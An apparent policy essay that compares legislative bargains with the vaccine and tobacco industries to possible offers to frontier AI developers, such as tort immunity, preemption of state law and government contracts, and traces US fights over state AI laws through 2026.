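The fund did not start operating until 1988 because the 1986 Act provided no money for it. In December 1987 President Reagan signed a law that put a charge on each dose. Pink Sheet's *Vaccine compensation* lists $4.56 for DPT, $4.44 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, 29 cents for polio, and 6 cents for the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine. Leaving out the pertussis component, which most of the lawsuits were about, cut the charge by almost 99%. Since 1997 the charge has been 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, however safe the vaccine is. This is simpler, but a maker that develops a safer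 vaccine no longer gets a lower charge.

The Act seems to have done most of what Congress wanted. Lawsuits against vaccine makers fell steeply, and companies introduced many new childhood vaccines. Some of the credit belongs to the federal government's decision in the 1990s to begin buying vaccines for children whose families could not afford them. Several childhood vaccines still ran short around 2001, when some makers had production problems and others left the market for reasons other than lawsuits.

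The fund has paid more than $5 billion and still holds about $4.6 billion, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a policy reference site. A balance that large could mean that the charge is too high or that the fund turns away too many families. Families complained that the process had become slow and hostile, and the House Committee on Government Reform's *House Report 106-977* examined the programme in 2000. Even so, families could still get compensation without winning a lawsuit, which helped legislators defend the limit on liability.

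### The tobacco settlement of 1997

Tobacco companies had much more to fear from the courts. From 1994 onwards, 41 states sued them to recover the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Smokers also brought class actions, in which one case decides the claims of a large group. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as nicotine-delivery devices, and the companies challenged it in court.

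On 20 June 1997, state attorneys general, private lawyers and the tobacco companies announced one deal to settle all of this. *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998) sets out its terms.

The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, starting with $10 billion at once and $8.5 billion in the first year, and rising to $15 billion a year from the fifth. They would accept FDA regulation, end outdoor advertising and stop using human and cartoon figures such as the Marlboro Man and Joe Camel. If smoking by minors did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten, they would pay fines of up to $2 billion a year.

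In exchange, the deal would have ended the states' suits and all class actions, and banned such suits in future. Individual smokers could still have sued, but not for punitive damages over past conduct. The deal would also have capped the damages the companies paid each year at a third of that year's payment under the deal, or about $5 billion once the annual payments reached $15 billion.

Smokers would have supplied most of the money. The companies would have needed to add about 62 cents to the price of a $1.95 pack, and they could have deducted the payments from their taxable income. As with Europe's carbon permits, the payments would have been much larger than the profit the companies stood to lose.

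The companies also offered to accept advertising restrictions that Congress could not easily impose. The First Amendment protects advertising to some extent, so a court might have struck down a law with restrictions as tight as the deal's. The companies therefore agreed to waive their rights in enforceable contracts, but they described protection from lawsuits as a necessary precondition. Congress had reason to take the offer seriously, because a Justice Department memorandum, *Universal Tobacco Settlement Act* (Johnsen 1998), warned of constitutional problems in the first Senate bill based on the settlement.

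### How the bargain came apart

The deal could take effect only if Congress changed federal law. By January 1998 Congress had distanced itself from many of the deal's terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Tobacco Settlement Isn't Setting Congress on Fire* (1998). Public health groups objected that the deal constrained the FDA, which would have had to show that a cut in nicotine would not create a black market. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large companies, called the deal an "unprecedented bailout". Litigation then exposed damaging industry documents, and legislators became less willing to protect the companies.

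Senator John McCain's bill, S. 1415, began as a copy of the settlement. On 1 April 1998 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a very different version by 19 votes to 1. It raised the cost to the companies by at least $150 billion, to more than $500 billion, and left out the liability limits they wanted, according to CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement*. The companies announced they would no longer negotiate. Some people in Congress and the White House thought they were bluffing.

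In May the bill's managers changed it again, with President Clinton's support. This version did offer the companies some protection, since it would have settled the states' suits and capped damages at $8 billion a year. But the cap was higher than in the original deal, and the bill did not give general immunity from class actions. Even this protection was in doubt, because Senators Judd Gregg and Patrick Leahy proposed an amendment that would have given the companies no special relief, according to a summary in the files of the Domestic Policy Council (1998).

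By then the companies were running advertisements in senators' home states that attacked the bill as a tax increase and an expansion of government. During four weeks of debate, senators raised the fines for missing the youth smoking targets to as much as $7 billion a year and assigned some of the money to tax cuts and the fight against illegal drugs. A majority of senators still supported the bill, but fewer than the 60 it needed. On 17 June a procedural vote sent it back to committee, where it died.

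In November the companies made a smaller deal that did not need congressional approval. They agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 26 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The other four states had already settled separately.

| Terms | Settlement, June 1997 | Senate bill, spring 1998 | Settlement with the states, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $368.5 billion over 25 years | More than $500 billion over 25 years | $206 billion over 26 years |
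| FDA regulation | Yes, with restrictions | Yes | No |
| Limits on advertising | Very strict | Strict | Moderate |
| Protection from private lawsuits | No class actions, and a cap on yearly damages | A higher cap, and no suits over addiction | None |

### Why it failed

The rise in price is the most visible explanation. Once the companies had accepted $368.5 billion, Congress knew they could afford at least that much, and Congress itself had promised nothing. A company that negotiates with people who cannot bind the legislature reveals how much it is willing to pay without getting a binding commitment in return.

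But most legislators who wanted tobacco regulation also seem to have objected to protecting the companies from lawsuits, whatever the companies paid. Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill that the companies might have accepted. It kept the broad protection from lawsuits and asked for $398.3 billion, only 8% more than the settlement, but it made no progress. Bills by Kent Conrad in the Senate and Vic Fazio in the House demanded about $500 billion and offered no protection from class actions.

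Their reluctance is easier to understand next to the other two cases. Congress wanted more reactors and vaccines, so companies could bargain by threatening to stop making them. Few health advocates would have objected if a cigarette maker had closed. The nuclear and vaccine limits also dealt mainly with future accidents, whose victims were still unknown. Tobacco's victims were already sick or dead, many had lawyers, and the documents suggested that the companies had known about the danger and hidden it, so a vote to limit those lawsuits would have looked like excusing what the companies had done.

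The third explanation is that the companies expected to do better in court. One senator argued the opposite in the Congressional Record (1998), saying that fear of "12 faceless men and women of a jury" had produced the offer. The timing supports him, because the companies' legal position did not clearly improve between June 1997 and April 1998, and the new documents probably made it worse. A federal appeals court did rule that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, but only in August 1998, two months after the bill had died. The Supreme Court agreed in 2000.

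The companies' outside option was to end the states' suits without Congress, as they had already done with Mississippi, Florida and Texas one at a time. In the November deal, they settled with 46 states for $206 billion, which suggests that roughly $160 billion of the original price was for everything else, chiefly protection from private lawsuits and the claims of the other four states. The Senate had raised the price by a similar amount while reducing that protection, so the companies were better off settling with the states alone and facing the private lawsuits.

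The tobacco companies risked large losses in court. In 2000 a Florida jury ordered them to pay about $145 billion in a class action of the kind that the 1997 deal would have ended. Appeals courts threw out the award, but the companies could not have known in 1998 that this would happen.

The bill therefore probably failed because legislators would not grant the companies liability protection, and the higher price made matters worse. Without the protection, the bill was an ordinary uncompensated rule, and the companies fought it as they would any other. After the vote of 19 to 1, legislators also seem to have overestimated their ability to pass the bill without the companies' agreement, so they offered too little to secure it.

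### The 2009 Act

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Earlier versions had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), but neither became law. The Senate passed the 2009 Act by 79 votes to 17. The Act lets the FDA control how companies make and market cigarettes, and the companies pay for this regulation through fees. It does not limit their liability to smokers, but it forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

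Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, supported the bill. Its main rivals opposed it, arguing that restrictions on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share, as AOL News' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill* reported. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the market at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Reynolds American, the next largest company, had about 28%. Smokers are more likely to stay with brands they know, such as Philip Morris's Marlboro, if companies can't advertise freely or launch new products easily.

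In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the bill "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades." Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, said supporting the bill would strengthen its reputation as a responsible manufacturer. Another of its reasons, according to Investor's Business Daily, was that the law would remove uncertainty about regulation. According to Landman (2009), Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, which opposed the bill, claimed that Philip Morris had negotiated it with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

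These explanations can all be true, but none of them shows that Philip Morris's support was decisive. The company had backed this kind of legislation for years without success, and in 2009 the bill also had a sympathetic president and large majorities in Congress. But with the company's support, the bill did not face the united industry opposition that had helped to kill the 1998 bill. The market advantage worked as a side payment to the company best placed to resist, at its competitors' expense, and legislators never had to vote for protection from lawsuits. The public kept its right to sue and got federal regulation eleven years after the Senate bill failed.

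## What governments could offer frontier AI developers

Frontier developers can ask investors for money, but only a government can override state laws, bar lawsuits or let competitors cooperate. Most proposals for compensating developers therefore offer legal advantages instead of cash.

### Preemption of state law

Congress could replace state AI laws with one national rule. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state law effectively binds it everywhere, as Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, although many have little to do with frontier models.

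Suppose complying with the federal rule costs a developer 30, and the strictest state's extra requirements cost another 20. Full preemption would remove the state requirements and save the developer 20. Floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws survive, would save it nothing unless that state decided the federal rule was enough. Full preemption also protects the developer from future state laws, which may be worth more than relief from existing ones. But it leaves people less protected if their states would have protected them better than Congress does.

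If Congress repeals the federal law or lets it lapse, any state laws still on the books can take effect again. Some supporters of preemption want only a temporary measure, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) calls for one. A developer that accepted permanent duties in return for temporary preemption would make a poor bargain.

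The Computer & Communications Industry Association claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The association lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its estimate assumes a ten-year pause on state rules (S&P Global, 2025). Only $39 billion would come from cheaper procurement as federal contractors became more productive, and the other $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue as the economy grew faster.

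Federal taxes take about 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion of extra output over ten years. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, that estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow the spread of AI and how much AI raises productivity. In another post, Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, put the total at no more than $269 billion, with $65 billion from procurement and up to $204 billion from taxes. Neither of his totals deserves much confidence, because they differ by a factor of more than two.

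The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out any harm that state laws would have prevented. And if it were right, it would weaken the case for using preemption as a side payment, because a Congress that expected to gain $600 billion from preemption would want to grant it even if developers offered nothing in return.

### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author on entity-based regulation, has worked out the most detailed offer in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The offer concerns torts, which are wrongful acts for which the injured person can sue.

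1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private certifiers, which must have technical expertise and be independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose to apply to a certifier. The certifier publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer about once a year.
3. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
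4. The immunity does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the certifier can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission reviews the certifiers regularly. If it finds that one has been negligent, it can revoke that certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier approved then loses its immunity.

If a customer used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could not sue the developer. They could sue if the model escaped from a test and defrauded them without any customer's involvement. Claims under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still be allowed.

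Ball mainly argues that AI will become as basic to the economy as electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be even harder to say which misuses of general intelligence a developer should have foreseen. He also expects lawyers to pursue the richest company rather than the most culpable one. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue. Ball adds that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the vaccine compensation programme.

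Many of the industries with this immunity are among the most heavily regulated in the country, as Ball partly acknowledges. The comparison with phone companies therefore supports immunity for AI developers only if certification is similarly demanding.

Because entry is voluntary, a government doesn't have to agree on terms with the whole industry. Each developer decides whether immunity is worth the burden of certification. A developer that loses its immunity can also leave the scheme, which ends its duties. But a developer that is sure its models are harmless will value immunity least, so the most overconfident developer may stay out.

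Competition between certifiers could also lower standards, as developers look for the most lenient one. Ball's answer is the collective penalty in the last step, which gives every developer a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the commission may hesitate to use this penalty because it would also penalize developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

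Ball also suggests weaker versions. Immunity might apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, a court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, or the developer might have no protection. These versions would leave victims of large accidents with more of their rights, but Ball expects some developers would decline if the protection were too weak.

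#### What California enacted

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813, a California bill based on the same idea. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, and its protection for certified AI shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat any claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
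| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| September 2026, as signed | No special protection, though the court can take an audit into account |

The first version went well beyond Ball's plan by protecting companies that used certified AI as well as those that developed it, and by covering negligence of every degree. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but keeps its cars on the road. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also worried that users would avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about them might make later harm look intentional.

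Consumer lawyers argued that immunity was unnecessary because a developer that met good safety standards could already tell a court so. If the standards were bad, they said, the developer's victims should not lose their rights. McNerney agreed to replace immunity with a presumption of due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version, but the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer include any protection from lawsuits.

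The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers neither immunity nor a presumption of reasonable care. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a developer liable. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. An audit may therefore help a developer persuade a jury, but could help the victim just as much if its findings are bad.

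California's final scheme is voluntary and offers almost nothing in return for joining. Trade associations had opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague standards, and both it and TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. After the immunity was removed, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", and in August 2026 the software trade group BSA argued that the state should first decide where verification was needed. These objections suggest that immunity alone would not have won the associations' support. They are weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the associations also represent many companies that would not train frontier models.

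Supporters of licensed verifiers still hope that other rewards will attract developers. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman mention lower insurance premiums, government purchasing rules and an Ohio bill that would presume a verified developer had taken reasonable care. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in the model's success. In June 2026, two members of the US House released a discussion draft that used the same kind of licensed verifier but required audits twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

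#### The case for leaving developers liable

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should face more liability. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil compares this to a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if releasing the model had been a bad idea. Weil would instead apply strict liability, so developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers do.

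His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to delay the release until better safeguards exist, while one with immunity only has to satisfy the certifier.

Liability does not deter a company from risking more harm than it could ever pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a court can collect up to $50 billion from a developer for each of these near misses. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, the damages can reflect a catastrophe costing up to $50 trillion. If only ten occur, the limit falls to $500 billion. Weil concedes that liability works badly if near misses are rare, and that a court would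 have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened.

Ball and Weil agree that developers understand their models better than regulators do. Ball wants competing certifiers to close the gap, while Weil wants developers to be liable for harm so that they have a financial reason to use what they know. If Weil is right, immunity denies victims compensation and also leads developers to skip precautions that they would otherwise have taken and that no certifier thought to require. This makes immunity harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power, where, as Weil points out, regulators know how to make plants safe.

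Weil and Ball also disagree about how much immunity is worth to developers. Weil thinks a developer that follows standard practice already has little to fear from negligence law, so immunity from it would be worth little. Ball thinks juries are unpredictable and one bad ruling could set the industry back by months, which would make immunity very valuable. Until courts have decided more cases about advanced AI, a legislature can't know how much the immunity it offers is worth.

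### Permission to cooperate on safety

Developers could save money by sharing safety research, test results and warnings about attacks. They could also agree to delay a dangerous capability, so that none of them lost customers by waiting. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly might break it. He suggests that the government or a private certifier could act as an intermediary.

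Congress could exempt specified kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. An exemption for sharing research might save each developer little more than some duplicated work, while one for agreements to delay products could be worth far more. Customers would be harmed if developers used safety as an excuse to raise prices or hold back useful products. An exemption for sharing test results carries much less of this risk than one for joint delays.

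Permission is easy to withdraw if it comes from an official rather than Congress. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge their plan, but it can change its mind, and states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

A government can also reward developers for sharing safety techniques without exempting them from competition law. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes letting a developer patent a safety technique but requiring it to license the patent to everyone at a modest fee. The developer would earn money from the technique but couldn't shut out its competitors, whose customers would bear part of the cost through higher prices.

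### Permits, energy and computing power

Training frontier models takes large data centres, which need construction permits and a great deal of electricity. Ball describes a proposal to relax federal permitting for data centres whose owners meet strict cybersecurity requirements, and calls it "eminently achievable".

Faster approval mainly saves the developer time. If it has spent $20 billion on a data centre that is waiting for a power connection, and its capital costs 10% a year, each year of delay costs it $2 billion plus lost revenue. Faster approval costs the government little, but people living nearby may face more noise and pollution with less chance to object, and other electricity customers may pay more if supply does not keep up.

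Once the data centre is running, a later government can't reimpose the permitting delay that the developer avoided, so the developer doesn't need to trust future politicians. The government can protect itself too, by making the security requirements a condition of the permit. But faster permitting suits rules about the building better than rules about the model, because a developer that already has its permit has no particular reason to accept limits on what it trains there.

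Publicly funded computing power is a weaker offer. It would be most useful to universities and small companies that can't afford their own. The largest developers already have huge data centres, and they might oppose the programme because it could help new competitors. The government could also withdraw the computing power by cutting the programme's budget.

### Government contracts

Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for developers that lead on safety. Members would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as a sign that federal contracts matter even to leading developers.

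A government contract is worth only as much to a developer as the profit it brings. A developer that earns a 20% margin on a $1 billion contract gains $200 million, or less if it has to turn away other customers to do the work. If the government passes over a cheaper or better product to award the contract, taxpayers pay more or get a worse one.

Contracts are also among the easiest payments to withdraw, because federal agencies can usually end a contract whenever they want. The government could threaten to do so to enforce the safety conditions, but it could also use that threat to demand something unrelated to safety. A developer would be unwise to accept a permanent rule in return for a contract that might last two years.

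### Cash, shares and buy-outs

Governments can pay developers to accept modest duties. Arbel suggests tax credits for safety research, modelled on those that encouraged drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. The credits are meant to change how rich companies spend their money. Arbel says that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% or 2%. Auditors would have to check that the research was really about safety, because work that makes a model more capable can also improve its scores on safety tests. Congress could reduce the credits in any later budget.

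Compensating developers for strict limits would cost far more. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. If a limit on training reduced the company's expected value by a tenth, its owners would lose $140 billion. Compensating them for that loss would cost 1,400 times the proposed annual budget of the federal centre that sets AI standards, which is $100 million.

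The government might not have to pay the full $140 billion. If the limit had an even chance of becoming law anyway, the owners should accept anything above $70 billion. They would also lose less if the limit applied equally to their competitors. But the other frontier developers would want compensation too, and the total would still run to tens or hundreds of billions. Even if the limit prevented a catastrophe that would have cost much more, voters would see only an enormous payment to some of the world's most valuable companies. This is probably the main reason cash seldom comes up in discussions of strict limits.

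The price is also hard to agree on, because much of a developer's value may depend on a small chance that it will dominate a very important technology. For example, a company might be worth $20 trillion if it succeeds and $0.42 trillion if it doesn't, and a strict limit could rule out success.

| Chance of dominance | Value without the limit | Loss from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.8 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
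| 5% | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 10% | $2.4 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

The middle row matches the current valuation, but nobody can show that 5% is a better estimate than 2% or 10%. The company's founders may believe the figure is 10% and so demand twice what outside investors would accept. They may also want to control the technology for its own sake, which share prices don't measure.

The government could buy shares in a developer so that the public gains if it succeeds. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. A 10% stake in a developer worth $1.4 trillion would cost $140 billion. At the market price, this would be more an investment than a side payment, because the seller would receive only what the shares are worth. The stake would also make regulation more expensive for the government, because a rule that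 cut the developer's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $14 billion. The government could sell the shares later, but a large sale might lower their price.

Buying the whole company would remove the owners' opposition. At $1.4 trillion, the purchase would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year, before any premium needed to get the owners to sell. The government would then have to regulate itself, and Weil doubts that liability would restrain it, because officials usually care more about political incentives than financial ones. The company's competitors would still be in business, and its researchers could leave to join them unless their contracts prevented it.

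## The United States bargain over state AI laws, 2025–2026

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to free AI developers from state laws without asking for anything in return. Legislators then tried several times to trade preemption of state laws for federal rules, but none of these proposals became law. By late 2026 the leading House bill would have imposed audits, incident reports and emergency orders on developers while leaving stricter state laws in force.

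Preemption is an unusual incentive to offer developers, because Congress provides it by taking away powers that belong to the states. Even if developers accept the terms, the deal can fail if enough legislators refuse to take those powers away.

### A payment with no price

The first proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into a budget package called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have overridden almost all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", as Bullock observes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the package, Broadband Breakfast reports. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the vote.

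Anthropic, a frontier developer, had also opposed the moratorium. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that blocking state laws without a federal plan would leave nobody protecting the public. Anthropic would accept preemption only if it came with federal rules, and Amodei proposed a national transparency standard that could then replace state laws.

In November President Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried again, this time seeking to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the ban would strip states of authority without creating any federal safeguards. This attempt also failed. Using a must-pass bill made the ban harder to reject, but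 it offered legislators who valued state laws nothing they wanted.

### Orders in place of a statute

After two defeats in Congress, the president tried to provide relief from state AI laws himself. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

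The order could not repeal state laws, but the administration could make them harder to keep. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a milder law that relies on notices to the public. The lawsuits may have hastened this, although the original law was already controversial.

In Utah, the administration opposed a bill while it was still in the legislature. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but then a White House office told the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters do not seem to have held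 the dispute against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

This pressure gave developers part of what preemption would give them without requiring them to accept any duties, which weakened their reason to trade. But they still had good reason to want a statute, because a later president can drop the lawsuits and revoke the order, and a campaign of this kind has to proceed state by state.

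On 20 March 2026 the White House released a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption of state AI laws to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Matt Schruers, the president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the framework showed how urgent it was to advance American leadership in AI. He also warned that rules out of proportion to the risk might be challenged in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called the framework "light on protection".

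Attitudes in Washington changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to let federal agencies examine new models for 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, and the order offered developers no preemption of state laws. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the order fell short of what many companies had hoped for, and that states were getting ahead of Congress.

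The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted his own proposal at the Capitol. OpenAI wanted Congress to build national rules out of existing state laws, an approach Semafor reported as "reverse federalism". The proposal drew partly on a fairly strict Illinois bill that Anthropic also supported. OpenAI also recommended mandatory review of new models. A leading developer was now offering to accept binding regulation, provided the rules were national.

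### Audits in return for a three-year freeze

Two House members published the first detailed version of the bargain on 4 June, in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, accepted real duties for developers. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had pressed for more oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption.

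The draft placed the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Federally licensed auditors would check the companies every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it put lives in immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

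Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, almost three-quarters of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

In return, for three years, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and victims could still sue under the common law, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). State attorneys general could receive the audit reports and help enforce the federal rules.

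DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years. This is the remedy for broken promises described earlier, but Trahan's office said the time limit on preemption was meant to make Congress return to the subject as the technology changed.

Developers would have given up less than the list of duties suggests, because California and New York had already passed laws requiring similar plans and incident reports, and Illinois was about to require audits. Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law and worries mainly about catastrophic risks, argues that the federal version would still have been stronger because the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for safety plans, whereas California has no realistic way to make xAI improve its "barebones" plan. But he also found that the draft did not clearly require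 a developer to act if an auditor judged its precautions inadequate.

#### How much the states would lose

The freeze covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but people disagreed about what this meant. Some commentators thought the freeze would override only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock calls that one-to-one preemption, because a federal rule on the same subject would replace each state rule, and he considers it a very reasonable compromise.

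He doubts that courts would have read the phrase so narrowly. *National Meat Association v. Harris* concerned a California ban on selling meat from pigs treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots could count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

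Bullock therefore expected the draft to override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly several states' laws on chatbots and children. He worried more about laws states had not yet passed. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and a freeze would stop them from responding to whatever the models of 2027 to 2029 could do. He concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but would do more harm than good unless its preemption were narrower.

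#### Who refused

Most of the public opposition came from people who wanted more regulation. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue".

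Some of these critics objected to the terms, and others to the trade itself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, so a stronger bill might have won him over. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, called any attempt to restrict what states can do unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

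The industry was divided over the draft. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the Information Technology Industry Council supported it. NetChoice, another trade group, complained that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House wanted preemption but had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

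The compensation Obernolte and Trahan had offered the states went to the wrong officials. It gave attorneys general information and a part in enforcing federal rules, but gave nothing to state legislators, who lost the power to write AI laws.

### A second buyer for the same payment

Within a week of the draft's release, news broke that the White House was negotiating a deal with senators that would exchange a three-year block on state AI laws for three online safety measures (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, citing Axios). The Kids Online Safety Act would give online platforms new duties towards children, and the NO FAKES Act would restrict digital imitations of people's voices and likenesses. The third was a federal age-verification rule. Blackburn, who had forced the vote against the moratorium, was leading the work on the text. Free speech groups objected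 to the plan.

Developers would have benefited from this trade because much of the burden would have fallen on social media companies. Google, Meta and xAI have ties to large platforms and would have borne some of it, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have borne less. None of the three measures required audits of frontier models.

The two offers also competed with each other. If Congress gave developers preemption in a child-safety law, it would have much less to offer them later in return for audits. A developer that thought the child-safety deal might pass therefore had a reason not to commit to the Obernolte–Trahan terms.

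### The FRONTIER Act

On 12 June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. The order officially barred foreign nationals from using the model, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock objected that officials had improvised with powers meant for other purposes and had given the company no due process. Developers now had another reason to want a federal statute, because it could limit what federal officials, as well as states, could do to them.

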